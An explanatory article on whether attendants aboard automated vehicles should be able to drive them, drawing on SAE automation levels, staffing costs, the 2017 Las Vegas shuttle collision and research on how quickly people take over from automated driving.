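# Should the attendant aboard an automated vehicle be able to drive it?

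## Who is the person aboard, and what can they control?

An automated vehicle is a car, shuttle, bus or truck that can travel for all or part of a trip without a human driving it. Its automated driving system, the hardware and software that replace the driver, steers, brakes and monitors the road. Many automated vehicles have still carried a staff member. In some, that person sits at a steering wheel, ready to use it. In others, the person rides among the passengers with a stop button within reach, or cannot affect the vehicle's movement.

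Engineers, operators and regulators have not settled how much control a person aboard an automated vehicle should have. The question is most pressing for staff who supervise the vehicle but do not normally drive it. If the automated driving system fails, or stops and does not resume, should they be able to drive the vehicle, or is everyone safer if they cannot?

### Level 3, Level 4 and the safe stop

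The common vocabulary comes from *J3016* (2021), a taxonomy published by the engineering standards body SAE International. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), according to how the human and the system divide the "dynamic driving task". This task consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to events on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling, but not choosing the destination or route. At Levels 1 and 2, a human driver does part of the task and supervises the software throughout. From Level 3 upward, the automated driving system does the whole task while engaged, but at Levels 3 and 4 it can do so only under the conditions its maker designed it for, such as certain roads, speeds or weather.

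Levels 3 and 4 differ in who or what must make the vehicle safe when the system fails or reaches the limits of its permitted conditions. This role is called the fallback, and at Level 3 a person fills it. When the system detects a fault or nears those limits, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person then resumes driving or, if necessary, brings the vehicle to a safe stop. This "fallback-ready user" need not watch the road, but must notice a request or an obvious mechanical failure, such as broken suspension. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, uses J3016's wording to say that the user must also be "properly qualified and able to operate the vehicle".

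At Level 4 the system is the fallback, so it must bring the vehicle to a safe stop without anyone aboard having to respond. A Level 3 system may manage this some of the time. An interview in the SAE magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) gives the example of a vehicle that can pull onto a shoulder where there is one, but has nowhere to go if a failure occurs on a bridge without shoulders. Because its maker cannot guarantee a safe stop, the system remains at Level 3.

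The distinction affects the controls. A Level 3 vehicle has to hand over the driving when the fallback-ready user asks for it, because that person may have felt a fault that the system does not monitor. A Level 4 vehicle is not expected to do so. According to SAE International, its designer may let a person take over, may delay the handover until it is safe (in the middle of a tight curve, for instance), or may rule it out altogether "in order to reduce crash risk". SAE's J3016 is a classification and imposes no requirements, so that phrase describes a legitimate design option and is not evidence that vehicles without manual controls crash less.

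A Level 4 fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or a system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A car stopped on a wide shoulder with its hazard lights on clearly qualifies, but one stopped in a live traffic lane is a harder case because J3016 accepts a stop within the current travel path in some circumstances.

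A legal commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) objects that this makes Level 4 circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever stop a given system can manage, then any system that reliably stops somewhere achieves it, and Level 3 ceases to exist. The commentary proposes splitting the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best stop the vehicle can make with its automated driving system in its present state. The *expected* condition is the best stop that a working system could make with the same vehicle on the same road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both conditions are a stop in the lane. If a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, because the vehicle can still get there. But the system can no longer detect whether the way is clear, so it stops where it is. On this view the system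 has failed, even if it made the best stop it could.

In the deer example, a person aboard who can see the road and steer could move the vehicle to the shoulder, provided that the steering and brakes still respond. A stop button alone would not help, because the system had already stopped the vehicle.

A vehicle's advertised automation level does not show whether it currently depends on a person aboard. Manufacturers assign the level according to what they intend the finished product to do, and SAE International says it is incorrect to classify a Level 4 prototype as Level 2 merely because a test driver supervises it. A shuttle can therefore run for years under a Level 4 label while a human serves, in practice, as its fallback.

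### Safety drivers, attendants and observers

A safety driver is a trained person in the driving seat who watches the automated driving system and can take over at any moment. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* calls this role an "in-vehicle fallback test driver". An attendant supervises the vehicle and its passengers but does not normally drive. The operator gives an observer no driving task, even if the observer sits in the driver's seat.

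Attendants fit the official categories badly. The earlier edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), has only three categories for people inside a vehicle: drivers, passengers and fallback-ready users. Anyone aboard while a Level 4 system is engaged counts as a passenger, with no role in operating the vehicle. An attendant with a duty to keep watch therefore has the same status as a commuter until they start to drive. If they steer with a handheld controller, they become a "remote driver" despite being inside, because this edition uses that term for anyone who operates a vehicle from somewhere other than the seat with the wheel and pedals.

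Companies put people aboard for different reasons, and not all of them call for driving controls. During testing, someone has to correct software whose faults are still unknown. A regulator or manufacturer may also insist on having a person aboard. The truck developer Aurora, for example, carried observers at the request of the company that built its trucks. Passengers may also need help with a ramp or a seat belt, or want someone to turn to when another passenger behaves badly, and an attendant doesn't need a steering wheel to help them.

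In practice, one person often does several of these jobs. The City of Toronto tested the Olli 2.0, a low-speed electric shuttle, on local and arterial roads for two months from September 2021. Under the plan, the employee hired to look after the shuttle was also its reserve driver. This attendant would always be aboard, able to take manual control and to decide what to do when the software could not determine whether the shuttle could proceed.

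### Five levels of control

The means that designers give to the person aboard can be set out in five steps, from least to most:

1. None: the person can talk to passengers and call a control centre, but cannot command the vehicle.
2. A stop control: a button, lever or screen command halts the vehicle, and the person cannot steer it.
3. Control of speed or of when to proceed: the person can slow the vehicle, hold it at a stop or release it, while the system still chooses the path.
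4. A handheld controller: the person can steer and move the vehicle at low speed, for instance around a parked van or out of a junction.
5. A full driving position: a seat with a steering wheel and pedals, from which the person can drive at normal speeds.

The person's authority, meaning their power to change what the vehicle does, depends on the operating rules as well as the controls. An observer whose employer forbids them to touch the steering wheel has no more authority than a passenger in the back. A stop control can also leave much of the response to the software. In J3016's example of a vehicle without driving controls, a passenger can make the vehicle stop by pulling an emergency lever, but the automated driving system determines whether it stops on an available shoulder or in its path.

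A person with a simple control can still have a demanding task. SAE International describes a Level 2 parking feature that moves a car only while someone holds down a button on the key fob. That person watches the car's path and releases the button if, say, a dog runs into the way. SAE classes them as a driver even if they are sitting in the back seat, because watching the road and reacting to it are part of the driving task. An attendant told to watch the road and press "stop" does much the same work, whatever the job title, and can respond only by stopping the vehicle.

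### What the person costs

Transport companies have a strong financial reason to run vehicles without staff. The Confederation of Passenger Transport (2025), the British bus industry's trade body, collected data from 55 operators for a representative week in June 2024. Drivers' wages made up 39.2 per cent of operating costs, and all labour made up 57.4 per cent.

Figures from elsewhere are broadly similar. *Resiliency of On-Demand Multimodal Transit Systems During a Pandemic* (2021), a study of Atlanta, cites an operating cost of $104.10 for each hour a bus is in service, of which the driver's pay and benefits make up $39.55, or about 38 per cent. *The economics of automated public transport* puts the driver's share at 40 to 70 per cent in Singapore and Australia, depending on the type of bus, 53 per cent for buses in Japan, and about a third in Santiago de Chile, where wages are lower. These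 estimates may not count the same items as costs, so comparisons between countries are rough.

Automation saves little of this money while somebody still has to be aboard. Human Transit's *Basics*, an introduction to transit costs, calls the single employee on a vehicle the "driver" whatever the job involves. This includes the person at the front of an automated train in the San Francisco Bay Area, who mostly watches for trouble. The cost of the service depends largely on the hours this employee works, which have to be paid for whether they are spent driving or watching.

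An attendant may earn less than a bus driver, but the saving is limited. On the Atlanta figures, an attendant who cost a third less than a driver would lower the hourly cost of the bus by about $13, or 13 per cent, before the operator paid for sensors, software or remote support. The problem is worse on small vehicles, because the full Atlanta driver cost is about $3.30 an hour for each place on a 12-passenger shuttle, compared with about 76 cents on a 52-passenger bus.

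An operator that expects to remove the attendant within a year has little reason to pay for a driver's seat and controls, or to recruit people qualified to use them. But attendants often stay longer than planned, and an operator that pays for one on every trip may reasonably want that person to be able to move a stranded vehicle.

### Who was still aboard in late 2026

The Hyundai-backed robotaxi company Motional shows how long it can take to remove the safety driver. Motional and its predecessor had offered rides in Las Vegas through Uber and Lyft since 2018, with a safety driver. In May 2024 the company paused the service until, in its words, "the unit economics are more favorable", according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Autonomous vehicle company halts Vegas operations, lays off 129*. Motional did not single out the safety driver's wage as the cause. It returned to Uber's app in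 March 2026, again with a human behind the wheel, and removed the driver on 2 December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*.

Motional's driverless service in Las Vegas began with fewer than a dozen cars and excluded the airport and highways. Remote staff can advise a car, for example to avoid a road, but can never drive it. Removing the safety driver has not made the business profitable. In CNA's *Hyundai-backed Motional launches driverless robotaxis on Uber in Las Vegas*, Motional's chief executive, Laura Major, says she does not think anyone has yet built a commercially profitable Level 4 system, and the company's expansion depends on cheaper sensors and computing. Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 4,000 vehicles in 15 US cities by then.

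Shuttles and buses have progressed more slowly, mostly on short or enclosed routes. MTV Uutiset's *Robottibussit ajelevat nyt Tampereella ilman turvakuljettajia* reported that robot buses on line 301 in Tampere, Finland, carried a safety driver from November 2025 and have run without one since June 2026, under remote supervision. The buses have room for 12 passengers and a top speed of 25 km/h.

Zurich Airport removed the safety person from its two staff shuttles in September 2026, after eighteen months and more than 15,000 kilometres. It planned to run them without passengers for about the first four weeks. cash.ch's *Flughafen Zürich lässt Shuttlebusse ohne Sicherheitsperson fahren* also reports that the airport retrained the former safety drivers to supervise remotely, and that each should eventually watch several vehicles at once.

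A larger test of the idea is in Rogaland, Norway, where automated buses had carried a driver since 2022. In April 2026, officials there approved a 52-passenger bus with nobody at the wheel. According to Futurism's *Norway Approves Autonomous Buses for Public Roads*, the bus was due to start in May on a loop past a hospital and a university, if it passed a conditional pilot.

Removing the person aboard does not always reduce labor costs. At Tallinn Airport in Estonia, the developer Auve Tech received permission in August 2026 to remove the onboard operators from eight-passenger shuttles that carry maintenance workers and tools between hangars. Each shuttle still needs its own remote supervisor, according to AviationPros' *Autonomous Shuttles Begin Driverless Airside Operations at Tallinn Airport*, so the service still pays one worker per vehicle. It will save money only if Auve Tech can assign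 several shuttles to each supervisor. At Atlanta rates of pay, a supervisor shared among four vehicles would cost about $10 an hour per vehicle.

Motional's cars and all these shuttles and buses started with a person aboard. This period ranged from about seven months in Tampere to roughly six years of service, with a break, in Las Vegas. In late 2026 this was still the usual way to introduce an automated vehicle on a new route. Tesla had also started its robotaxi service with monitors in the cars.

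## Why would a fallback operator need real authority?

The case for giving a fallback operator real authority starts from the idea that nobody can deal with a hazard they cannot affect. A minor collision in Las Vegas in 2017 is a useful test of that idea because federal investigators recorded the attendant's job, which controls he could reach and how long he had to act.

### The Las Vegas collision

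On 8 November 2017, an automated shuttle began carrying the public around a 0.6-mile (1 km) loop in downtown Las Vegas. The French company Navya built it, the transport company Keolis North America ran it, and the American Automobile Association (AAA) sponsored it. The shuttle could carry 15 passengers and had no steering wheel or pedals. Just after noon that day, with seven passengers and an attendant aboard, it approached a delivery truck that was backing into an alley.

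The shuttle's sensors detected the truck at 45 metres and tracked it from then on, according to *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Navya had programmed the shuttle to stop 3 metres from any obstacle, and it began to slow at 30 metres. At 3.1 metres, when it was moving at less than 1 mph, the attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution.

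The shuttle stopped, but the truck kept coming. The attendant and the passengers waved at the driver, and the attendant struck the window with his palm. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's right front tyre hit it. Nobody was hurt, the damage was slight and both vehicles stayed in service.

The truck driver saw the shuttle turn into the street and assumed it would stop a "reasonable" distance away. He looked left, waited for a pedestrian to clear the alley, and was turning his attention back to the right when he hit the shuttle.

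A handheld controller would have let the attendant steer the shuttle and sound its horn, but it was in an enclosed space at one end of the passenger compartment, and he did not get it. He told investigators that he had considered switching to manual mode but had very little time, and that manual mode was not intended for emergencies. Pressing the stop button had also made the shuttle harder to move, because it turned off the motor and applied three types of brakes. The NTSB does not say how long it would have taken to get the shuttle moving again.

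Jeff Zurschmeide, a journalist who was aboard, wrote in Digital Trends' *I was on the self-driving bus that crashed in Vegas* that the street behind the bus was empty for about 20 feet (6 metres). He thought most human drivers would have backed into that space, or at least sounded the horn. He also remembered having plenty of time to watch the truck approach, but the attendant remembered it differently. Both may be right, since eleven seconds is a long time to watch a truck but a short time to open a compartment, take out a controller, restore power and drive away.

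The truck covered roughly 3 metres in those eleven seconds, an average of about 1 km/h. At that pace, if the shuttle had backed up 6 metres, the truck's driver would have had about twenty more seconds to notice it.

### What Keolis told the regulator

Keolis needed federal permission to import the shuttle, which did not meet all US safety standards because it lacked ordinary driving controls. In its application to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, the company said that attendants, whom it called "drivers", would be aboard whenever the shuttle ran. It said they would be trained in every aspect of the shuttle's operation and in a position to take control if needed, and that the shuttle was fully equipped for this in manual mode.

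Keolis had described a human backup to the regulator, but its policy was that manual mode was not for emergencies, which kept the attendant from acting as a backup when one was most needed.

The two statements can be read as consistent. Attendants regularly took over with the controller to load the shuttle onto a tow truck, park it, and steer around a stopped vehicle, because the automated driving system could not leave its mapped path. If "needed" meant only unhurried jobs like these, Keolis had told NHTSA the truth. But an official reading the application would have had little reason to take the word so narrowly.

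The attendant did not lack skill. He had driven 40-foot motorcoaches for about three years, held a commercial licence and had trained on the shuttle with the manufacturer's engineers.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the collision was the truck driver's decision to back into the alley and his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away to let him finish. The one contributing cause it named was that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control in an emergency.

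After the crash, Keolis told attendants to take the controller out of storage at the start of each trip and keep it available throughout, which put the horn and steering within reach. The NTSB does not mention any change to the rule that manual mode was not for emergencies, so Keolis may have made the controller easier to reach without permitting attendants to use it in a case like this one.

### The argument from responsibility to authority

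The general argument that the Las Vegas case supports has three premises:

1. The attendant is answerable for dealing with hazards to the vehicle and to the people in and around it.
2. Stopping the vehicle does not remove every hazard.
3. The attendant can move the vehicle out of danger only with controls that are within reach, that work at that moment, and that the operating rules allow them to use.

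If all three are true, an attendant who has only a stop button will sometimes be unable to carry out the duty the operator has assigned them.

Whether the attendant is responsible for hazards depends on the job, and in Las Vegas he clearly was. Navya's training booklet made attendants responsible for the security of passengers inside the shuttle and pedestrians outside it. Navya, AAA and the city all required someone aboard to supervise and intervene if necessary. Nevada law defined the driver of an automated vehicle as whoever causes the automated driving system to engage, and the attendant had started the shuttle in automated mode. Under SAE's taxonomy, however, he would have been a passenger.

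The argument for giving an attendant driving controls assumes that the attendant has a duty to take over, which an observer does not. A company can therefore accept the argument and limit the attendant's job to helping with ramps and seat belts, which doesn't require driving controls. But then someone or something else has to be the fallback, and the company can no longer tell a regulator that a person aboard will take control if needed.

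The second premise is at least sometimes true. In Las Vegas the shuttle stopped as Navya had programmed it to, and stopping left it in the path of the truck. The car in the Stanford commentary that stops in its lane after hitting a deer is in a similar position.

Whether attendants need to be able to drive depends heavily on how often a shuttle stops somewhere dangerous, which one slow collision cannot establish. The Las Vegas pilot went on to run for 1,515 hours and carry 32,827 riders, but those totals do not include a count of dangerous stops. Braking probably deals with most of what appears in front of a vehicle with a top speed of 25 km/h. It does not help with a hazard moving towards the vehicle, or with one the vehicle creates by standing still, for instance across a tram track. If such cases are rare enough, an operator could reasonably decide that letting attendants drive would cause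 more harm than it prevented.

Without using the controls, the attendant could still wave or press an intercom button to speak to Navya's control centre in Lyon, where staff could watch live video from the shuttle. Staff could technically have driven the shuttle from Lyon too, but Navya did not allow this because the network delay made it unsafe. A faster and more reliable remote service would weaken the third premise, because an attendant who can get someone else to move the vehicle at once has less need to move it himself.

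The Las Vegas shuttle met none of the conditions in that premise because the controller was shut away, the stop button had turned off the motor, and company policy ruled out using manual mode in an emergency. If Keolis had solved only one of these problems, the attendant still could not have moved the shuttle in time.

### Ability, authority and responsibility

The human-factors researcher Frank Flemisch and others who worked on highly automated cars turned the same intuition into a design principle. It uses three terms. Ability is having the skill and the means to do something, including enough time and the right tools. Authority is what a person is allowed to do. Responsibility is what they have a duty to do and must answer for afterwards. The principle is that, for any share of the driving,

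responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

A person's responsibility for an outcome should not exceed their authority to control it, and that authority should not exceed their ability. All three match when a parent crosses a busy road with a small child, because the parent can judge the traffic, decides when to cross, and is to blame if something goes wrong.

In these terms, storing the controller in a compartment reduced the Las Vegas attendant's ability, and company policy reduced his authority. He was still just as responsible for the people in and around the shuttle.

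The principle that authority should match ability and responsibility can also count against manual controls. An attendant who has a steering wheel but has never practised with it has more authority than ability. This may be more dangerous than having too little authority, since the attendant could steer the vehicle into a pedestrian. When an attendant has more responsibility than authority, the principle allows either adding authority or removing responsibility, and the choice has to depend on which arrangement is safer.

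A person's ability also changes from moment to moment. Someone who can easily move a stopped shuttle may be unable to do anything about a collision half a second away. Flemisch and his colleagues accepted that an automated system should take over in an emergency that leaves a human no time to react. In HAVEit, a European research project on automated cars and trucks, the designers still let the driver override the system in such emergencies because the law at the time required it. They acknowledged that this broke their own principle.

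Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems* that the common view that the human must always have final authority over the automation is correct only in some contexts. The case for giving an attendant authority is therefore strongest where the hazard develops slowly and the attendant can see it clearly. Conditions in Las Vegas were close to this, since the truck approached in full view at less than walking pace, although whether eleven seconds was enough depends on how quickly people can take over.

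Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, later connected these concepts to accountability and "meaningful human control". Co-author David Abbink explains the term in the TU Delft interview *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone*. He says responsibility should always rest with people, never with an "autonomous system", and that people who use such systems must have "a realistic chance to intervene".

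### The moral crumple zone

The phrase in the title of that interview comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. This happens when people hold the nearest operator responsible for events that the operator had limited control over.

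One of her main examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and news coverage in the following weeks focused on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another reading, which misled them. Elish does not deny that they made mistakes, but she argues that attention to those mistakes hid the decisions of the people who designed the control room, managed the plant and regulated it.

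Some reactions to the Las Vegas collision fit this pattern. In a statement quoted by Consumer Reports, the city said that the "shuttle did what it was supposed to do". When the NTSB published its findings, the trucking magazine Land Line ran the headline "Safety board blames trucker, self-driving shuttle attendant for crash". The NTSB states that it does not assign fault or blame, and its contributing cause describes the attendant's situation rather than anything he did wrong. The headline also omitted Keolis, whose policy was that manual mode was not for emergencies and which had not yet required attendants to keep the controller at hand.

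The Las Vegas case is a mild example of a moral crumple zone, though. A headline is much less serious than a prosecution, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that Keolis punished the attendant. Elish also limits the idea to public perceptions of blame, which may influence legal liability but are distinct from it, and she says that not every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a computerised radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and press reports attributed them to the computer. By the time the public heard of the accidents, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

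Elish's work also complicates the case for giving attendants more control. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of an aircraft they should have been able to recover. All 228 people aboard died. The pilots had a full set of controls and the authority to use them, and much of the American coverage focused on their failure to respond correctly. Elish argues that years of monitoring an autopilot had left them badly prepared to take over suddenly, and that the cockpit's design added to their confusion. She raises a similar concern about the safety driver in the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona.

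Giving attendants a steering wheel does not protect them from unfair blame, and may even make them easier to blame, because others can point to a control they failed to use. An operator that installs driving controls mainly to reassure a regulator, without giving staff the training, information and time to use them, leaves its attendants more exposed to blame than if they had only a stop button.

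### Would a horn have been enough?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that preventing the Las Vegas collision would have taken very little. Zurschmeide suggested a horn for the attendant and software that would let the shuttle reverse when something came towards it. The NTSB also used the horn as its example of a control the attendant could not easily reach. The shuttle already had one, but the button was on the controller in the closed compartment. A second button on the wall, beside the emergency stop, might have prevented the collision at almost no cost.

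Automatic reversing also looks feasible. The shuttle could travel with either end in front, and its roof sensors covered all directions, so most of the work would have been in software.

The sceptic is right that this collision does not show that a shuttle needs a driver's seat. It supports a horn within reach and a way to back up a few metres. But a horn helps only if the other driver hears it and reacts in time, and automatic reversing helps only in situations the designers foresaw. In this case, the idea of reversing came from a passenger after the crash. In another incident, the safe move might be forward past a barrier or sideways onto a verge. A person with a general-purpose control can attempt a manoeuvre nobody planned for, which is both the main benefit and the main danger of such a control. And if the attendant reverses the shuttle, even for a few metres, the sceptic has already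 granted some authority to move it. The remaining disagreement is over how much authority the attendant should have, and whether something between a stop button and a full driving position would be enough.

The other common objection is that the truck driver caused the collision, so the attendant's controls are irrelevant. The evidence against the driver is strong. Police cited him for backing into an exit-only alley, and investigators who reconstructed the scene found that he could have seen the shuttle through his windows and in his mirrors.

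Some in the trucking industry thought that even this was unfair to the truck driver. A commentary in Heavy Duty Trucking complained that truck drivers might now have to answer for their "interactions" with driverless vehicles as well as for their own trucks. Elish gives this view some support by suggesting that other road users can also become a moral crumple zone. Google's test cars were often hit from behind, and she thinks their unusual caution may have misled the drivers following them. The 3-metre stopping distance in Las Vegas could have misled the truck driver in a similar way, as a human driver might have stayed further back from a reversing truck. Still, the truck driver had much more control over the collision than the attendant did, so it is hard to see him as taking the blame for a machine.

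Much of a driver's work is handling other people's mistakes, and a fallback operator takes on that work too. A motorist who sees a truck backing towards their car will sound the horn or move out of the way if they can, whoever would have to pay for the damage. The Las Vegas attendant recognised the danger and knew how to operate the shuttle. If he had already been holding the controller, he could at least have sounded the horn.

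## How quickly can a person take over?

In laboratory experiments, people start to brake or steer on average about 2.7 seconds after an automated driving system alerts them to take over. The Las Vegas attendant had eleven seconds, but the experiments don't show that this was enough time. Nearly all the participants sat in a driving seat with the controls in front of them, and the 2.7 seconds covers only the time until they began to brake or steer, not the time they needed to deal with the hazard.

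Researchers call this interval the takeover time. They compare it with the time budget, which runs from the request to the moment it becomes too late to avoid the hazard. The budget has to cover both the takeover time and the manoeuvre.

### From the alert to the first action

Suppose someone is typing a message while their car drives itself, and an alarm sounds. They have to notice it, stop typing, look up, and move their hands to the wheel and a foot to the brake. They also have to work out what is happening on the road, choose between braking and steering, and then do it.

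In *What determines the take-over time?*, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015) timed several of these steps in a moving simulator at the carmaker Daimler. Their 89 participants followed an SUV along a motorway at 120 km/h while they wrote texts and searched the internet on a screen in the centre console. After two easy takeovers, the SUV swerved aside, revealing a broken-down vehicle. The alarm gave participants 4.9 to 6.6 seconds before a collision, allowing for some automatic braking by the car. Traffic filled the lane to the left, so they could avoid a collision only by braking.

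Participants who were not already watching the road looked up after 0.69 seconds on average. Hands reached the wheel after 1.14 seconds. People who had often glanced up braked after 1.63 seconds, while those who had kept their eyes off the road longest, for up to 44 seconds at a stretch on average, braked after 2.31 seconds. The two groups did not differ significantly in how soon they touched the wheel.

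Zeeb and her colleagues conclude that people move their hands and feet almost by reflex when the alarm sounds. A person can grab a steering wheel without knowing anything about the traffic. Understanding the traffic can't begin until the person looks at the road, and then they have to find the vehicles that matter, judge how they are moving and form a picture of the whole scene. The two processes overlap, but people usually have their hands and feet in place before they understand the scene.

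In this experiment, only two participants hit the broken-down vehicle. The others who crashed all hit cars in the left lane, probably because they had started to steer before they realized the lane was full.

A second experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, in 2016, found the same pattern in less urgent situations. Its 79 participants wrote an email, read the news, watched a video or did nothing else while the car drove. These activities did not change how soon they put their hands back on the wheel. But after taking over, those who had been reading or watching a video strayed 8 to 9 cm further from the centre of the lane.

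A person may begin to drive before they fully understand the situation. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (2021) cites gaze studies in which drivers who had already taken control needed more time to perceive everything relevant around them. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) therefore calls the first control input "an incomplete measure of readiness". Even when a sensor detects hands on the wheel and confirms that somebody is able to steer, that person may not yet know where to steer.

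### What the 2.7-second average covers

The 2.7-second figure comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 experiments involving a total of 4,556 participants. The experiments yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group or test condition, and the mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. Only five of the experiments used a real car.

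Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because the experiments set very different tasks. The longest came from a test that gave people a 60-second countdown, and they used about a third of it. In another test, people only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and they did so in 0.87 seconds.

The standard deviation was 1.45 seconds, but it measures the spread between test conditions, not people, so it doesn't show how long the slowest person takes. Typically, most people take over quickly and a few take much longer. In Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 26 drivers resumed control with no time pressure after reading a newspaper or monitoring the system. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports that they took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

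An operator that relies on a person as the fallback has to consider the slowest takeovers. Average takeover times leave out people who never respond. Nine participants in the emergency in Zeeb's 2015 study did not brake at all, so they have no braking time to include. Zhang and colleagues point out that such omissions make the published averages look better than they should.

To find out what lengthens a takeover, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiment, where only one thing had changed.

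| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| No alert | +0.58 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual alert* | −1.41 s |

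*Five or fewer studies.

These effects cannot simply be added together, because each comes from a different set of experiments. Age had no consistent effect, even though some experiments compared people in their twenties with people around seventy. One explanation is that older drivers are more cautious and take over promptly even when they could wait.

Abilities and experience may matter more than age. *Highly automated driving*, a 2025 experiment, tested which of them predict whether someone avoids a collision during a takeover. Working memory was the strongest predictor, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Oddly, people who were better at suppressing impulses were more likely to crash. An operator can easily ask for driving experience when recruiting attendants, but testing their working memory would be harder to justify based on one experiment.

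### Is a faster takeover a better one?

The first row of the table shows that people take over more slowly when they have more time to do so. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing what drivers can do from what they are motivated to do. With time to spare, people check their mirrors and settle into a driving posture before they act. A short takeover time therefore often means that the driver faced an emergency.

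Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, tested how the length of the warning affects a driver's takeover. In a BMW simulator, participants did a visual search task on a tablet while the car drove at up to 120 km/h. An alarm sounded either 5 or 7 seconds before the car would reach an accident in its lane. The results cover 28 people, after the researchers excluded four who had paid extra attention to the road.

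The group given 5 seconds to take over began to brake after 2.06 seconds on average, compared with 3.10 seconds for the group given 7. But the 5-second group drove worse. They looked in their mirrors less and relied more on the brake, and three of them stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Even with 7 seconds, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes.

A separate group drove manually throughout and came upon the same accident without an alarm. The people who had to take over braked and swerved two to three times as hard as these manual drivers, and a difference remained even when they had two extra seconds.

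Within a single emergency, taking over faster seems to help. In Zeeb's 2015 experiment, 45 per cent of the slowest group crashed, compared with 15 per cent of the fastest. Participants chose how often to look up, so the groups may also have differed in other ways, such as general caution. Still, the result fits the view that someone who understands the scene sooner can brake sooner and is less likely to swerve into another car.

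Designers should give people enough time to take over, and help them use it well, rather than aim for the shortest possible takeover time. *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022) also favours alerting drivers earlier.

There is less agreement on how much time is enough. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles from 2010 to 2025 and found recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In ten experiments that recommended a budget and also reported takeover times, the average takeover took 2.65 seconds and the recommended budget left a further 6 seconds. On these figures, most of the budget is for the time after the person has started to drive.

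According to Liang and colleagues, results improve as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, then level off and slowly decline. A driver who sees nothing wrong may mistake a very early alert for a false alarm and ignore it. This curve is a hypothesis drawn from the literature, and they have not yet fitted it to data. The 6-second margin is also rough, because the experiments behind it used different standards for a good takeover. Zhang and colleagues say that their own averages are unsuitable for deciding what time budget is safe.

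### How far does the vehicle travel?

The distance a vehicle needs in order to stop has two parts. It first travels at full speed until the person acts, and then it brakes. If *v* is the speed, *t* the takeover time and *a* the rate of braking,

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*.

The table below shows how far a vehicle travels before braking for each of three takeover times, and how far it travels while braking at 3 m/s², a firm but not extreme rate. Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds overall and 3.6 seconds for people holding a device. Ten seconds is a generous allowance that also appears in rules for automated cars.

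| Speed | In 2.7 s | In 3.6 s | In 10 s | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h (a shuttle) | 19 m | 25 m | 69 m | 8 m |
| 50 km/h (a car in town) | 38 m | 50 m | 139 m | 32 m |
| 105 km/h (a truck on a motorway) | 79 m | 105 m | 292 m | 142 m |

A shuttle at 25 km/h therefore needs about 27 metres to stop after an average takeover, and a truck at 105 km/h needs about 221 metres. The human delay makes up a larger share of the total for slow vehicles because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. It accounts for 19 metres, or 70 per cent, of the shuttle's stopping distance but only 36 per cent of the truck's. If the shuttle's software detects the obstacle and brakes at once, it saves most of those 19 metres. A person can improve on that only when the software has missed something or when braking is the wrong response.

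For the truck, the difficulty is giving enough warning. To guarantee ten seconds at 105 km/h, the system has to detect a situation it cannot handle from nearly 300 metres away. It may be able to do this for roadworks on its map or the end of its permitted route, but not for a load that falls off the vehicle in front. Gold and colleagues note that the time a driver can have depends on the sensors' range and their ability to predict a problem.

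### When no alert comes

In a silent failure, the system does not detect that it has reached a limit, so it does not alert the person to take over. The software may fail to detect a pedestrian or misread the lane markings, and the vehicle keeps driving. The person aboard has to notice the error before the rest of the takeover can begin.

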